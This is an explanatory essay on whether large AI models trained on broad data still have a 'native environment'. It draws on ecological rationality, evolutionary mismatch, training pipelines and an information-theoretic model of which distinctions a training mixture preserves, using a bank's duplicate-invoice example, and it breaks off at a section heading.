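# Do AI systems trained on internet-scale data and open-ended tasks still have a native environment?

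## Native environments, mismatch and how AI systems are trained

A native environment is the set of conditions that shaped an agent's ways of acting. Psychologists and evolutionary biologists use the idea to explain why a habit or instinct that works well in the setting that shaped it can go wrong in another. The idea matters most for heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. A heuristic depends on regularities in its environment, so anyone relying on one needs to know which environment shaped it.

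A frog or a human being has a native environment, though identifying it may take years of fieldwork. It is less clear whether the largest AI systems have one. Developers train them on trillions of words, on many kinds of practical tasks and sometimes in worlds that a program generates endlessly, so they seem to have encountered almost everything. Perhaps no environment is foreign to them any more, or perhaps they still have a native environment and the variety only makes it harder to identify. The difference matters to a bank that lets a model handle its payments, because it could affect whether good test results hold up in the bank.

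### Rules of thumb and the places where they work

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected to theories of choice that expected people to list every possible outcome, rank the outcomes and attach a probability to each. He thought real organisms settle for decisions that are good enough, and that the environment often has a structure that lets them simplify their choices without losing much. From the 1990s onwards, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues built a research programme on this idea about the environment and called it ecological rationality. On this view, a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the environment where someone uses it, so no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022, in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*).

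From the start, this view competed with that of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who compared people's judgments with the rules of logic and probability, found systematic errors and blamed heuristics for them. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, side openly with Gigerenzer and reply that many of the errors came from tasks people rarely meet outside a laboratory. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which arise from a visual system that copes very well with ordinary scenes.

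One example is take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996 for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Someone using the rule goes through the clues in order of reliability and picks the city favoured by the first clue on which the two differ, ignoring the remaining clues.

In a hypothetical country, three facts determine a city's size. Every city starts with 100,000 inhabitants, and being a regional capital adds 400,000, an airport 200,000 and a university 100,000. That makes eight kinds of city and 28 pairings of different kinds. When two cities differ on a clue, the one that has it is larger in all 16 pairings for the capital, 12 of 16 for the airport and 10 of 16 for the university. Take-the-best therefore checks the clues in that order and stops at the first one on which the cities differ.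 It correctly picks a capital with neither airport nor university (500,000 people) over a non-capital with both (400,000). It gets all 28 pairings right because each clue adds more people than all the clues ranked below it combined. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos give this as the general condition, and clues that meet it are called non-compensatory.

A method that adds up all three clues with the correct weights would do equally well here but take more work. It can do worse if it has to estimate the weights. Suppose a visitor has seen only a few cities and concludes that the three facts add 400,000, 250,000 and 200,000. Adding these up, the visitor wrongly chooses the city with the airport and the university. Take-the-best would still choose correctly, because it needs only the order of the clues, which is still correct in this sample.

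In a neighbouring country the same facts add 400,000, 300,000 and 200,000. The order of the clues is the same, so take-the-best works through them as before, but an airport and a university together now outweigh the status of capital. The rule therefore picks the wrong city in that one pairing out of 28. How often a traveller errs depends on which pairings they meet. A traveller who meets all pairings equally often errs about 4% of the time, but one for whom half of all comparisons are of this kind errs half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. How well a heuristic works therefore depends on two features of the environment: how the clues relate to the thing one wants to know, and how often each situation comes up.

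Conditions that suit simple rules seem to be common. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite Özgür Şimşek's work on 51 real-world datasets. In the median dataset, a rule that takes one clue at a time did as well as multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing several clues at once, in about 90% of cases.

### Evolutionary mismatch

Natural selection also fits traits to surroundings, but much more slowly. Evolutionary mismatch occurs when the surroundings change faster than a trait can adapt, and the usual example is the human taste for sugar. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes this taste as an if–then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it at once. People who followed this rule did well where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. Now that companies mass-produce sweet food, the same rule contributes to metabolic disorders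 and heart disease. Newborns respond with pleasure to sweet tastes, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, and in the United Kingdom only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep within the recommended limit for free sugars.

Such stories are easier to tell than to verify. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence about a trait, the ancestral environment it evolved in and the new environment it now operates in. A case counts as mismatch only if three conditions all hold at once.

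The environment must have changed. In the sugar case nobody doubts this.

A change in the environment causes a mismatch only if it matters to the trait, and most changes do not. Lloyd and colleagues cite an experiment on water insects, which find ponds by the polarised light that water reflects. Solar panels reflect it even more strongly, and the insects lay their eggs on them. When the experimenters added white borders that do not polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive. The borders left the panels just as unfamiliar to the insects but changed the one property that triggers their response.

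A mismatch must also make the outcome worse. A trait can meet new conditions and do no harm, or even some good by luck, and Lloyd and colleagues use the word mismatch only for the harmful cases. A mouse in a house without cats, for example, lives in conditions that are new to its escape reflexes but is no worse off. Harm can also occur without mismatch. Yong and colleagues point out that anxiety in the face of a real threat is unpleasant, but it is also the normal working of an evolved system under familiar conditions.

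Even in the sugar case, mismatch may be only one of several causes. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* accepts that modern diets differ greatly from ancestral ones but argues that past scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating.

Lloyd and colleagues make two further points that bear on machines. First, biologists have to define an ancestral environment (John Bowlby called it the environment of evolutionary adaptedness) separately for each trait, because selection pressures define it. An organism therefore has many native environments, some hundreds of millions of years older than others. Second, a native environment can be highly variable. People whose ancestors lived with strong seasons evolved skin that tans, which helps them cope with change. But someone who spends the year indoors and then a day on the beach gets burnt, because that pattern of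 exposure hardly ever occurred in the past. So a flexible trait can be as badly mismatched as a fixed one when the pattern of variation is new.

### How developers train a large model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. It is very different from a rule with three clues, and with trillions of examples to learn from, it has much less need to get by on little data. But its success, like a heuristic's, depends on the structure of its environment. Its behaviour reflects regularities in what its developers trained it on, and works where those regularities hold.

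The chip maker NVIDIA has published the training method and much of the data for a model with 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Its report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes the usual sequence of training stages. The first is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens in 19 broad categories, including web pages, code, mathematics, academic writing, legal documents and text in eleven languages besides English. "Environment" at this stage could mean the world the text describes or the text itself. The text itself seems more accurate, since the network's input contains no cities or court cases, only what people and machines have written about them, in proportions the developer chooses.

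Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of good replies. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model built for command-line work, describes training on more than 290 billion tokens of such examples over two rounds. The developers computed the error only on the assistant's own words and tool calls, so the model could see the user's instructions and the tools' output but was not trained to predict them. At this stage the environment is a conversation that someone else has written, and the behaviour it shapes is the assistant's replies.

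In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call a task, together with its tools and scoring method, an "environment". This use of the word comes closest to the biologist's because the model's own actions now have consequences. NVIDIA ran one such stage on a mixture of reasoning, coding, safety, chat and agent tasks. It also trained more than ten specialist models and had the main model learn from them.

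The IQuest-Q1 developers varied the harness, the software that passes an agent instructions, gives it tools and returns the results. They collected attempts under several harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and several versions of each, to improve performance across harnesses. This precaution makes sense only if a model can grow used to the software around it as well as to the tasks. They also excluded failures caused by faults in the environment from the learning signal, so that the model would not adapt to a broken tool.

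These stages used to be fairly separate but have begun to merge. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns pull requests (proposed changes to a piece of software) into tasks that an agent can run and a test can check. More than 84% of the raw requests were converted successfully. After filtering, the pipeline yielded 1.1 million records of agents at work, about 91,000 tokens each. Similar material from other sources brought the total available for pretraining to 134 billion tokens. A network pretrained on this data learns from examples of agents acting before anyone rewards it for acting. Much of the data records the behavior of earlier models, so those models are part of the network's native environment.

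### Distribution shift, coverage and weight

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. An input is out-of-distribution if it is absent from the training data or very unlikely given that data. A shift can happen without any such inputs. The traveller who keeps meeting the one awkward pairing of cities, for example, is seeing a familiar case far more often. A shift meets the requirement that the environment has changed, but it is not a mismatch if the change affects nothing the model relies on or does no harm.

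The coverage of training data is which situations occur in it, and the weight of a situation is how often it occurs and how strongly it affects what the system learns. Developers adjust weight deliberately. Quality-filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of NVIDIA's first 15 trillion training tokens, a phase meant to give breadth, and about 38% of the last 5 trillion, which favoured quality. Web text was covered throughout, but its weight fell. The company also reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) over those last 5 trillion tokens, so a token's weight depended partly on when it appeared in training.

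An experiment in the same report suggests how much a subject's weight in the training mixture can matter. NVIDIA took a smaller model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, less than 1% of the original amount, with specially prepared legal material in the mixture. Its average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, was 74.7, compared with 64.6 without that material. Some of the gain may be practice at the format, since several of the added datasets closely resemble LegalBench's own tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained on trillions of words is equally competent in every subject.

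Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, puts the two notions into mathematics. He treats training as an ecology, meaning a weighted collection of prediction problems, and asks which differences in the world a model has to keep track of in order to predict as well as possible. Write W for the true state of the world, X for the model's internal code for that state, C for the text so far and Y for the next token. The lowest average error that a given code allows is

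L = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The H term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the state of the world were known exactly, and no training can remove it. The I term is the information about the world that would have helped predict the next token but that the code discards. It is zero exactly when the code merges only states that no training text distinguishes.

So a model can perform perfectly by the standard of its training and still miss some differences. Suppose every text in the training data treats two versions of a software library alike. The model can then represent them as one without doing any worse in training. If it is deployed on a system where only the newer version deletes files without asking, it will make a mistake that its training performance gave no sign of. Dalla Riva describes this as deployment refining the training ecology, meaning that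 the model now needs distinctions it did not need in training. Under his assumptions, examples in the prompt cannot restore such a distinction while the network's parameters stay frozen.

That failure comes from a gap in coverage. The other failure he predicts comes from the low weight of rare cases. If the two versions do differ, but in only one text out of many millions, telling them apart lowers the average error by very little, and any pressure towards a simpler code will remove that distinction first.

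Dalla Riva tested the theory on a very small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), with translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* as its native environment and the undeciphered Voynich manuscript as foreign text. The measured quantities agreed with the theory. But the theorem concerns the best prediction a given code allows, not the prediction training achieves, and he does not claim to model frontier systems. Experiments on large models are needed to find out how often they lose a distinction that later turns out to matter.

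### Four views

This question has four competing answers. The first is that training on enough variety leaves a system with no native environment. The second is that a native environment survives as a weighting of situations, much as evolutionary psychologists came to define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of past conditions rather than a place. The third is that the world always contains more than an agent has learned. This view builds on a contrast that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, between small worlds, whose possible states can be listed in advance, and large worlds, whose states cannot. The fourth is that a system's skills may work almost anywhere while the goals it uses them for remain specific to its training. The four views differ on what variety in training teaches, how models perform on tasks unlike any they have met, and whether goals generalize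 as skills do.

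## The view that broad training leaves no native environment

A native environment has to end somewhere. Ponds belonged to the one that shaped how water insects lay their eggs, and solar panels lay outside it. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, may have trained on so much that their environment no longer ends anywhere that matters in practice. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

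1. Mismatch happens when a heuristic meets conditions outside those that shaped it, so the shaping conditions must have a boundary.
2. Developers train frontier models on such varied material that the boundary has disappeared for practical purposes. Almost nothing that users ask for lies outside it.
3. Mismatch therefore cannot explain why such a model fails in use.
4. The explanation must be a lack of capacity (the network cannot do the task at all), of information (nobody gave it a fact it needed) or of effort (it spent too little computation on the task).

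The claim about the boundary can hold even if a model has not seen every sentence before. A newly worded complaint about a lost parcel can resemble thousands of earlier ones closely enough for the same response to work.

Suppose a bank's model pays one invoice twice. It may lack the capacity to keep several hundred open invoices apart. Perhaps nobody told it that this supplier gives an invoice a new number when resending it, or perhaps it approved the payment without searching the ledger. The bank can respond to these problems with a stronger model, better instructions or a compulsory check. The error would instead be due to mismatch if duplicate invoices shared a number in training and the model kept relying on that pattern where it no longer held. The bank would then have reason to expect related errors that it cannot yet identify.

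No researcher seems to defend all four steps, so the argument has to be pieced together from several sources. Evolutionary biologists such as Lloyd and colleagues require that the environment must have changed. Researchers in open-endedness, the study of systems that keep generating new challenges, hope that endless variety makes an agent general. One example is the DeepMind team that trained agents in XLand, a generator of game worlds. People who test foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) report that the boundary is hard to find. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, come closest to the last step, because they trace many failures to missing knowledge or capability. But they also hold that no training set can cover open-ended use. A survey, *Reliable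 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), contradicts the conclusion, describing even extremely large models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data".

### Text as a record of human situations

People write about the situations they act in, such as prices, illnesses, harvests and disputes with landlords. A model trained on their writing may therefore have learned how such situations usually go, and its training would overlap with its later use.

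*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) relied on this overlap to study human psychology. Gigerenzer had counted company names in major newspapers to estimate how often people came across them. Jagadish and colleagues instead asked Claude-v2, an early model from Anthropic, to name pairs of quantities in which one predicts the other, such as calorie intake and weight. They then asked it for 20 plausible pairs of numbers for each, which produced about 10,000 small problems. Roughly 75% of the relationships were straight lines, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the lines rose and passed close to zero. After comparing the problems with 60 real-world datasets, the researchers judged that the mixture reflected real regularities. They did the same for problems of sorting things into two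 groups, using 28 real datasets.

Next they trained a transformer from scratch on the generated problems and compared its behaviour with that of people in 15 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models. In experiments where people chose between two options, it was the best model for an estimated 73% of participants when the options had two attributes and 63% when they had four. Its lead was small in one sorting experiment, at 43% against 41% for the best older model.

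This is good evidence that text carries the statistics of everyday numerical relationships, but weaker evidence that training has no boundary. Claude-v2 may have read about some of the public datasets used for comparison, so part of the resemblance could be memory. The researchers had no real datasets for the choice problems and used another set of generated problems as the baseline. When they asked language models to make the choices themselves, the models fitted human behaviour less well than the transformer did, so a model can apparently contain a good record of human situations without acting in them as people do.

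One part of the study seems to show ecological rationality on a small scale, with transformers acquiring different heuristics from different environments. The researchers generated three sets of about 7,000 choice problems and trained a separate transformer on each. The transformer trained on problems whose attributes came in order of importance relied mostly on one attribute, much as take-the-best does. The one trained on problems where every attribute pointed in the same direction weighted them all about equally. The third, trained without either restriction, settled on a weighting in between. People had used the matching strategies in the corresponding experiments. A defender of the no-boundary view can reply that a model trained on all three kinds of problem would learn to recognise which kind it was facing.

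### A boundary that researchers struggle to find

Testing a program on unfamiliar input was simple when the program sorted pictures into a fixed list of categories, because researchers could show it something missing from the list. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, point out that this does not work for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary words and have no fixed list. Most developers also keep their training data private. Lin, Bai and colleagues write that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs "becomes ill-defined". Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, report the same difficulty for language models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, could not tell whether high scores on older image tests reflected generalisation or earlier exposure to the same distortions.

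These reports don't establish the no-boundary argument, because they would read the same if a boundary existed that outsiders could not see. The researchers' next steps suggest that there was such a boundary.

Lin and colleagues changed the definition of out-of-distribution to mean an object in an image whose meaning models had learned poorly in training, for example because it sat unnoticed in the background or had an unusual shape. They built about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about such objects and tested ten models, which did clearly worse than on ordinary images even though the kinds of object were common. Some of the drop probably came from how the cases were selected, because the researchers used the scores of other image-and-text models to pick out the difficult ones.

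Suresh and colleagues trained a small network on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos, which they knew were outside its training data. They examined its response with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. When every word contained a typo, the network used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The count also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with ordinary broad training, so this kind of measure might identify unfamiliar inputs without access to the training data.

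They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for this second drop, since the model could reason for as long as it needed and most of its reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. The typos may have removed information, since one wrong letter can change a technical term, or the models may have been too small to cope with them. Unfamiliarity is an odd explanation, because the models were trained on web text, which is full of typos. The result is better evidence that having a disturbance in the training data is not enough to make a model robust to it.

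The answer may also differ between stages of training. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format. The model may have seen many such requests in pretraining but none in instruction tuning, and it then fails to follow an instruction about something it learned in pretraining. On this account, the claim that training has no boundary is most plausible for pretraining.

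Even in deployment, the situations a model meets are not fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution on which a language model is evaluated. A familiar exam question becomes a different problem if the examiner starts deducting marks for wrong answers. Deployment data also depend on the model's own behaviour, because people change what they ask once they have seen what it does. Text written before a model's release cannot reflect those changes.

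### Selection for flexibility

Besides filling gaps in coverage, variety might make an agent good at handling change, if conditions keep changing while the agent develops. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed this for human evolution and called it variability selection. Live Science's *How Humans Became Masters of the Earth* quotes him as saying that human ancestors adapted "to novelty and to change itself". He offered the idea as an alternative to the savanna hypothesis, that our ancestors adapted to dry grassland as Africa lost its forests. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* describes this as a shift from asking which conditions early humans lived in to asking how fast those conditions varied.

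A made-up example shows how selection could favour flexibility. A specialist leaves three surviving offspring in wet generations and an average of 0.2 in dry ones, while a flexible organism leaves 1.5 in both. The specialist does better while the wet spell lasts. But after one wet and one dry generation, its line has shrunk to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size, while the flexible line has grown to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, acknowledge that the flexible organism's temporary disadvantage is a controversial part of the hypothesis. They cite experiments in which bacteria with lower competitive fitness succeeded in a variable environment because they had more potential for later adaptation.

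To test the idea, they used cycles in the Earth's orbit to predict when the East African climate should have swung most strongly between wet and dry. Their model gives eight periods of high variability in the past five million years, each lasting more than 192,000 years. Dust and sediment from the sea floor varied more in those periods. The first and last known appearances of human lineages, new technologies and migrations also fell within them more often than chance would predict.

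Later evidence is mixed. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* (Foerster, Asrat and colleagues, 2022) supports a link. Andrew Cohen, who co-wrote it, also led a study that found no link between environmental variability and the rate at which species of large African mammals appeared or died out. He told the University of Arizona that the data were "very inconsistent" with the idea, though he and his co-authors allowed that it might hold at other scales. They studied mainly antelopes and their relatives, because human fossils are too rare, and they measured species turnover, which is not a direct measure of flexibility.

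*Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) did use human fossils, including 166 estimates of brain size. Larger brains were associated with more consistent rainfall, the opposite of what variability selection suggests, but the relationship explained little of the variation, and the data had low power to detect effects of long-term variability. At Olduvai in Tanzania, one of the sites that Potts and Faith use, *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity* reports that vegetation stayed stable for about 40,000 years through wetter and drier phases.

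Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, accept that the climate varied but argue that selection for adaptability "widens a reaction norm rather than displacing it". A reaction norm is the range of forms or behaviours that one set of genes can produce in different conditions. They conclude that variability cannot explain why human brains kept growing, and their rival theory attributes the growth to a decline in prey size. Their objection is a problem for Potts's account of human evolution, but the argument about AI requires only that the range widens. A widened range still has limits, just as skin can adjust to sunlight but an indoor worker may still burn on the beach.

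It is uncertain whether the same pressure acts on a neural network, though it plausibly does in pretraining. Developers score the network by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying those probabilities. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many good predictions, as the dry generation did for the specialist. But reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, and the specialist has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.5. A large network can also avoid the choice by learning one behaviour for wet conditions and another for dry.

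The form of the variation may matter too. According to *Evaluating refugia in recent human evolution in Africa*, many theoretical models link variation across space to generalism and variation over time to plasticity, the ability to change in response to conditions. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a network trains on law, cookery and code together, which looks more like variation across space. By this analogy, broad training would produce a generalist that handles many known habitats, but the no-boundary view needs more than that.

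### Adapting without further training

A model can still learn from its prompt after its parameters stop changing. If the prompt contains a few examples of a new task, the model often finds the pattern and continues it, which researchers call in-context learning. If this works for any new condition, a gap in training hardly matters, because the model can learn what it needs from the prompt.

The transformer that Jagadish and colleagues built shows how training can produce this ability. For each problem, it received an input, predicted the answer, saw the correct answer and moved on to the next input. Training reduced the loss

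ℓ = Σ −log p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the input at step t and yₜ the correct answer. Each sequence came from a different problem, so memorising one relationship was of little use. The network had to learn how to work out a relationship from examples, and it could still do so after the researchers froze its parameters.

Earlier work has shown that such a network approximates the best possible learning procedure for the distribution of tasks in its training. When the researchers tested their transformer on straight lines, it could adapt to both rising and falling ones, but its average squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. Falling lines are mirror images of rising ones and no harder in themselves, so the difference most likely arose because rising lines were much more common in training. Dalla Riva's result sets another limit, since under his assumptions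 examples in a prompt cannot restore a distinction that training has erased.

Wang and colleagues describe a limit that even further training could not remove. They define the set of inputs a model can reach as

R(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ gives an expected loss of at most ε on x}

Here Θ contains every parameter setting that practical adjustment could produce, and ε is the tolerated error. They argue that some inputs always lie outside this set, including questions about events after training or about private documents, and calculations that need more exactness than a network can deliver. They propose an agentic system that diagnoses what is unfamiliar about an input, chooses a response such as searching or using a calculator, and checks the result. They admit that their proof that outside resources extend the set is "tautological by design", and they do not claim that current systems of this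 kind perform better.

Their remedies match the diagnoses in the no-boundary argument quite closely. Searching supplies information, a calculator supplies capacity, and checking is a form of effort. But they regard these failures as distribution shift, and argue that coverage fixed in advance cannot include every shift that open-ended use will bring. Anyone who uses their diagnoses to support the no-boundary view has to explain why the gaps so often concern things that came after training or were never in it.

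### What the view predicts

If the view is right, unfamiliarity alone does not lower a model's performance. A frontier model should do equally well on two tasks that need the same reasoning, even if only one was common in training, as long as it has the facts and time it needs for both. Better instructions, better tools or more computation should remove most failures in deployment, and models of equal ability from different developers should fail on much the same tasks even though their training mixtures differ. Rising scores on tests meant to be unfamiliar fit the view, but greater capacity would raise those scores under the other views as well.

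A lasting gap in performance between two such matched tasks would refute this view. In the bank's case, suppose the model is told that the supplier renumbers its invoices, has the ledger and enough time to search it, and explains the rule correctly when asked. If it still paid more duplicates for this supplier than for one that keeps its numbers, a lack of information or effort could not be the reason. Its success with the other supplier would rule out a general inability to do the task.

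In NVIDIA's legal experiment, a small amount of extra legal training raised the model's average accuracy by about ten points. A defender of this view can say that the model had simply lacked information. One could test this by putting the same legal material in the prompt of the model without the extra training. If its score rose as much, the defender would be right.

A defender could also blame every remaining gap on a lack of capacity, which would make the view impossible to refute. Capacity therefore has to mean something researchers can measure beforehand, such as success on the familiar version of the same task. The test with rising and falling lines comes close to this kind of comparison, and its result went against the view. But that transformer had trained on only about 10,000 problems, so a defender can fairly ask for the same test on a model trained on trillions of words.

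## The view that a native environment is a weighting of situations

Evolutionary psychologists have a definition of a native environment that requires no boundary, whereas the argument that broad training leaves no native environment assumes there must be one. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defines the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, the field's name for an evolved trait's native environment, as a statistical composite of the environments that a population's ancestors met. It is "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". The composite weights each property of those environments by how often it occurred and how much it affected fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants), and it excludes properties that never interacted with the trait.

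Suppose a band of early humans crossed a grassy plain every day and went through a severe drought once in thirty years. For a trait that helps the body store fat, the drought may have far more weight than the plain, because it determined who survived. A situation's weight in a model's training likewise depends on both its frequency and its consequences.

### A mixture in place of a boundary

Many people have taken the term to mean one particular world. As Laland and Brown note in *Sense and Nonsense* (2002), researchers generally thought of it as the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, inhabited by Stone Age hunter-gatherers. The anthropologist Paul Turke complained that this turned the past into a "featureless monolith". Tooby and Cosmides replied that early humans lived in many habitats and that nobody should call our species adapted to, say, the Kalahari desert. A composite can describe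 any amount of variation. They still used "Pleistocene" as shorthand, because that epoch was long enough for nearly all human adaptations to take their modern form. One exception they give is the ability of adults in herding populations to digest milk.

Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, find the same idea in the models that researchers use. In these models, the native environment is a set of parameters whose values represent a weighted sum of past environments. Researchers who study adaptation to high altitude, for instance, try to establish where in a varied landscape earlier generations lived.

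The mix of situations can change even when each situation is familiar. People rarely feel sexual interest in those they grew up with, and one explanation is that the mind estimates kinship from how much time two children spent together in their first years. Among hunter-gatherers this was a reliable clue. Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements, raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children later showed little sexual interest in one another. Growing up among other children was not new, but in the kibbutzim it no longer meant being related to them. Tooby and Cosmides add that this explanation holds whether or not the avoidance harms anyone. Under the stricter usage of Lloyd and colleagues, the case would count as a mismatch only if the avoidance did harm.

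In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons proposed a narrower term, the adaptively relevant environment, for the features that a particular adaptation has to interact with to bring its advantage. Each adaptation has its own, so a person can be inside some of these environments and outside others at the same time. A city dweller's eyes still work with light, shadow and edges, much as their ancestors' eyes did, but the same person's taste for sugar evolved before there were supermarkets.

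On either definition, variety changes a native environment but doesn't remove it, because even a mixture of a million situations has proportions. An agent can therefore meet only familiar situations and still face a mismatch, either because the situations occur in different proportions or because clues that used to occur together no longer do. Most of what a bank sends to a model may be mismatched in this way. Each invoice, email and ledger entry resembles thousands in the training data, but the bank's mixture of them may differ from the training mixture.

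### Which differences a training mixture preserves

For language models, Dalla Riva's training ecology makes the idea precise enough to calculate with. It starts with a list of possible states of the world, each with a probability. In each state w, the next token Y after a context c has the probability distribution P(Y | c, w). A context therefore works like a question whose answer may depend on the state, and its weight is how often it appears in the training data.

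A context that leads to the same next token in every state does not help separate the states, however often it occurs. The training ecology is like the evolutionary composite in this respect, since the composite leaves out properties that never interacted with the trait.

The I term in his formula is the excess prediction loss, the part of the error that arises because the model's code X gives several states the same label.

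If several states share a label, the best the model can do is predict the average of what follows in each of them, weighted by their probabilities. An average costs extra bits wherever the states really lead to different next tokens. It costs nothing where they agree. That is why the excess is zero exactly when the model keeps apart all the states that its training distinguishes, or in symbols:

excess = 0 if and only if, whenever X(w₁) = X(w₂), P(Y | c, w₁) = P(Y | c, w₂) for almost every training context c

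"Almost every" allows exceptions only among contexts that together have zero weight. The model can merge everything else, and the simplest code with zero excess does.

The theory gives the defender of broad training some support. Suppose a developer replaces a share α of the training mixture with new material. For any two states, the new degree of separation is

(1 − α) × old separation + α × separation in the new material

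As long as α is below 1, two states that the old mixture separated still differ to some degree in ways that affect the loss, and the new material may separate others. Dalla Riva also proves that a model with zero excess on a mixture has zero excess on every part of it, so a perfect generalist does as well as a specialist in the specialist's own field.

The old separation shrinks to 1 − α times its original size. This does not harm a model with enough capacity to keep every difference, but real networks have limited capacity.

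### When a rare difference is worth keeping

To represent that limit, Dalla Riva adds a price β for every bit of detail in the code and assumes that the model minimises

J = L + β × H(X)

where L is again the lowest average error that the code allows, and H(X), the entropy of the code, measures how much detail it carries. Take a group of states that share a label and consider splitting the group into two parts, A and B, where λ is the share of the group's probability that falls in A. The split is worth making if

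G > β × h(λ)

G is the average number of bits that distinguishing A from B saves in predicting the next token, over all training contexts. The term h(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ) is the number of bits needed to record which part a state belongs to. If G is below the threshold, the model does better by merging the two parts, even though it loses some accuracy.

Suppose half of a bank's suppliers resend invoices under the same number and the other half assign a new number. An invoice arrives with a familiar amount and an unfamiliar number. The next word should be "duplicate" if the supplier renumbers invoices and "new" if it doesn't. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of supplier predicts the right word, but one that has merged them can only give each word a probability of one half, a loss of one bit.

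Suppose one training context in 1,000 depends on this difference, while the other 999 continue in the same way for both kinds of supplier. Then G is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 bit. The two kinds are equally likely, so recording the kind takes one bit, and with a penalty of β = 0.01 per bit, recording it adds 0.01 bit to the objective. Since 0.001 is smaller than 0.01, the model merges the two kinds. Its average training loss rises by 0.001 bit, which hardly anyone would notice. At a bank where half of all contexts depend on the difference, the same merger would raise the average loss by 0.5 bit, 500 times as much.

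The difference would have survived if more than one training context in 100 had depended on it. The developer could reach that threshold by mixing in material from the bank. If this material makes up a share α of training, the gain becomes (1 − α) × 0.001 + α × 0.5, which exceeds 0.01 once α passes about 1.8%. A small amount of targeted training can therefore restore a distinction that a huge general corpus left too weak.

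A model can also lose a distinction when its corpus grows. Suppose that 12 contexts in 1,000 depend on the difference, and that the resulting gain of 0.012 bit is the minimum needed for the model to learn it. The developer then doubles the corpus by adding poetry, chemistry and travel writing unrelated to invoices. The gain drops to 0.006 bit, so the model loses the distinction and becomes worse at invoices, despite having trained on twice as much text. In practice, developers usually build a bigger network for a bigger corpus, which would presumably lower the minimum gain needed. Dalla Riva does not estimate that minimum for any real network.

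The example is also harsher than reality because it treats the two kinds of supplier as bare items on a list. A real model can read a note that the supplier renumbers its invoices and apply its general ability to follow stated rules. That ability helps in so many contexts that it is easily worth learning. The threshold is most likely to matter for differences that do not follow from anything else the model has learned.

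A difference may also vanish only partly. Dalla Riva takes interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of networks, to suggest that a network short of space may store weak features on top of one another and so read them with more noise. If so, the bank's model would be unreliable with renumbered invoices, and might get some of them right one day and wrong another.

### Tests on very small models

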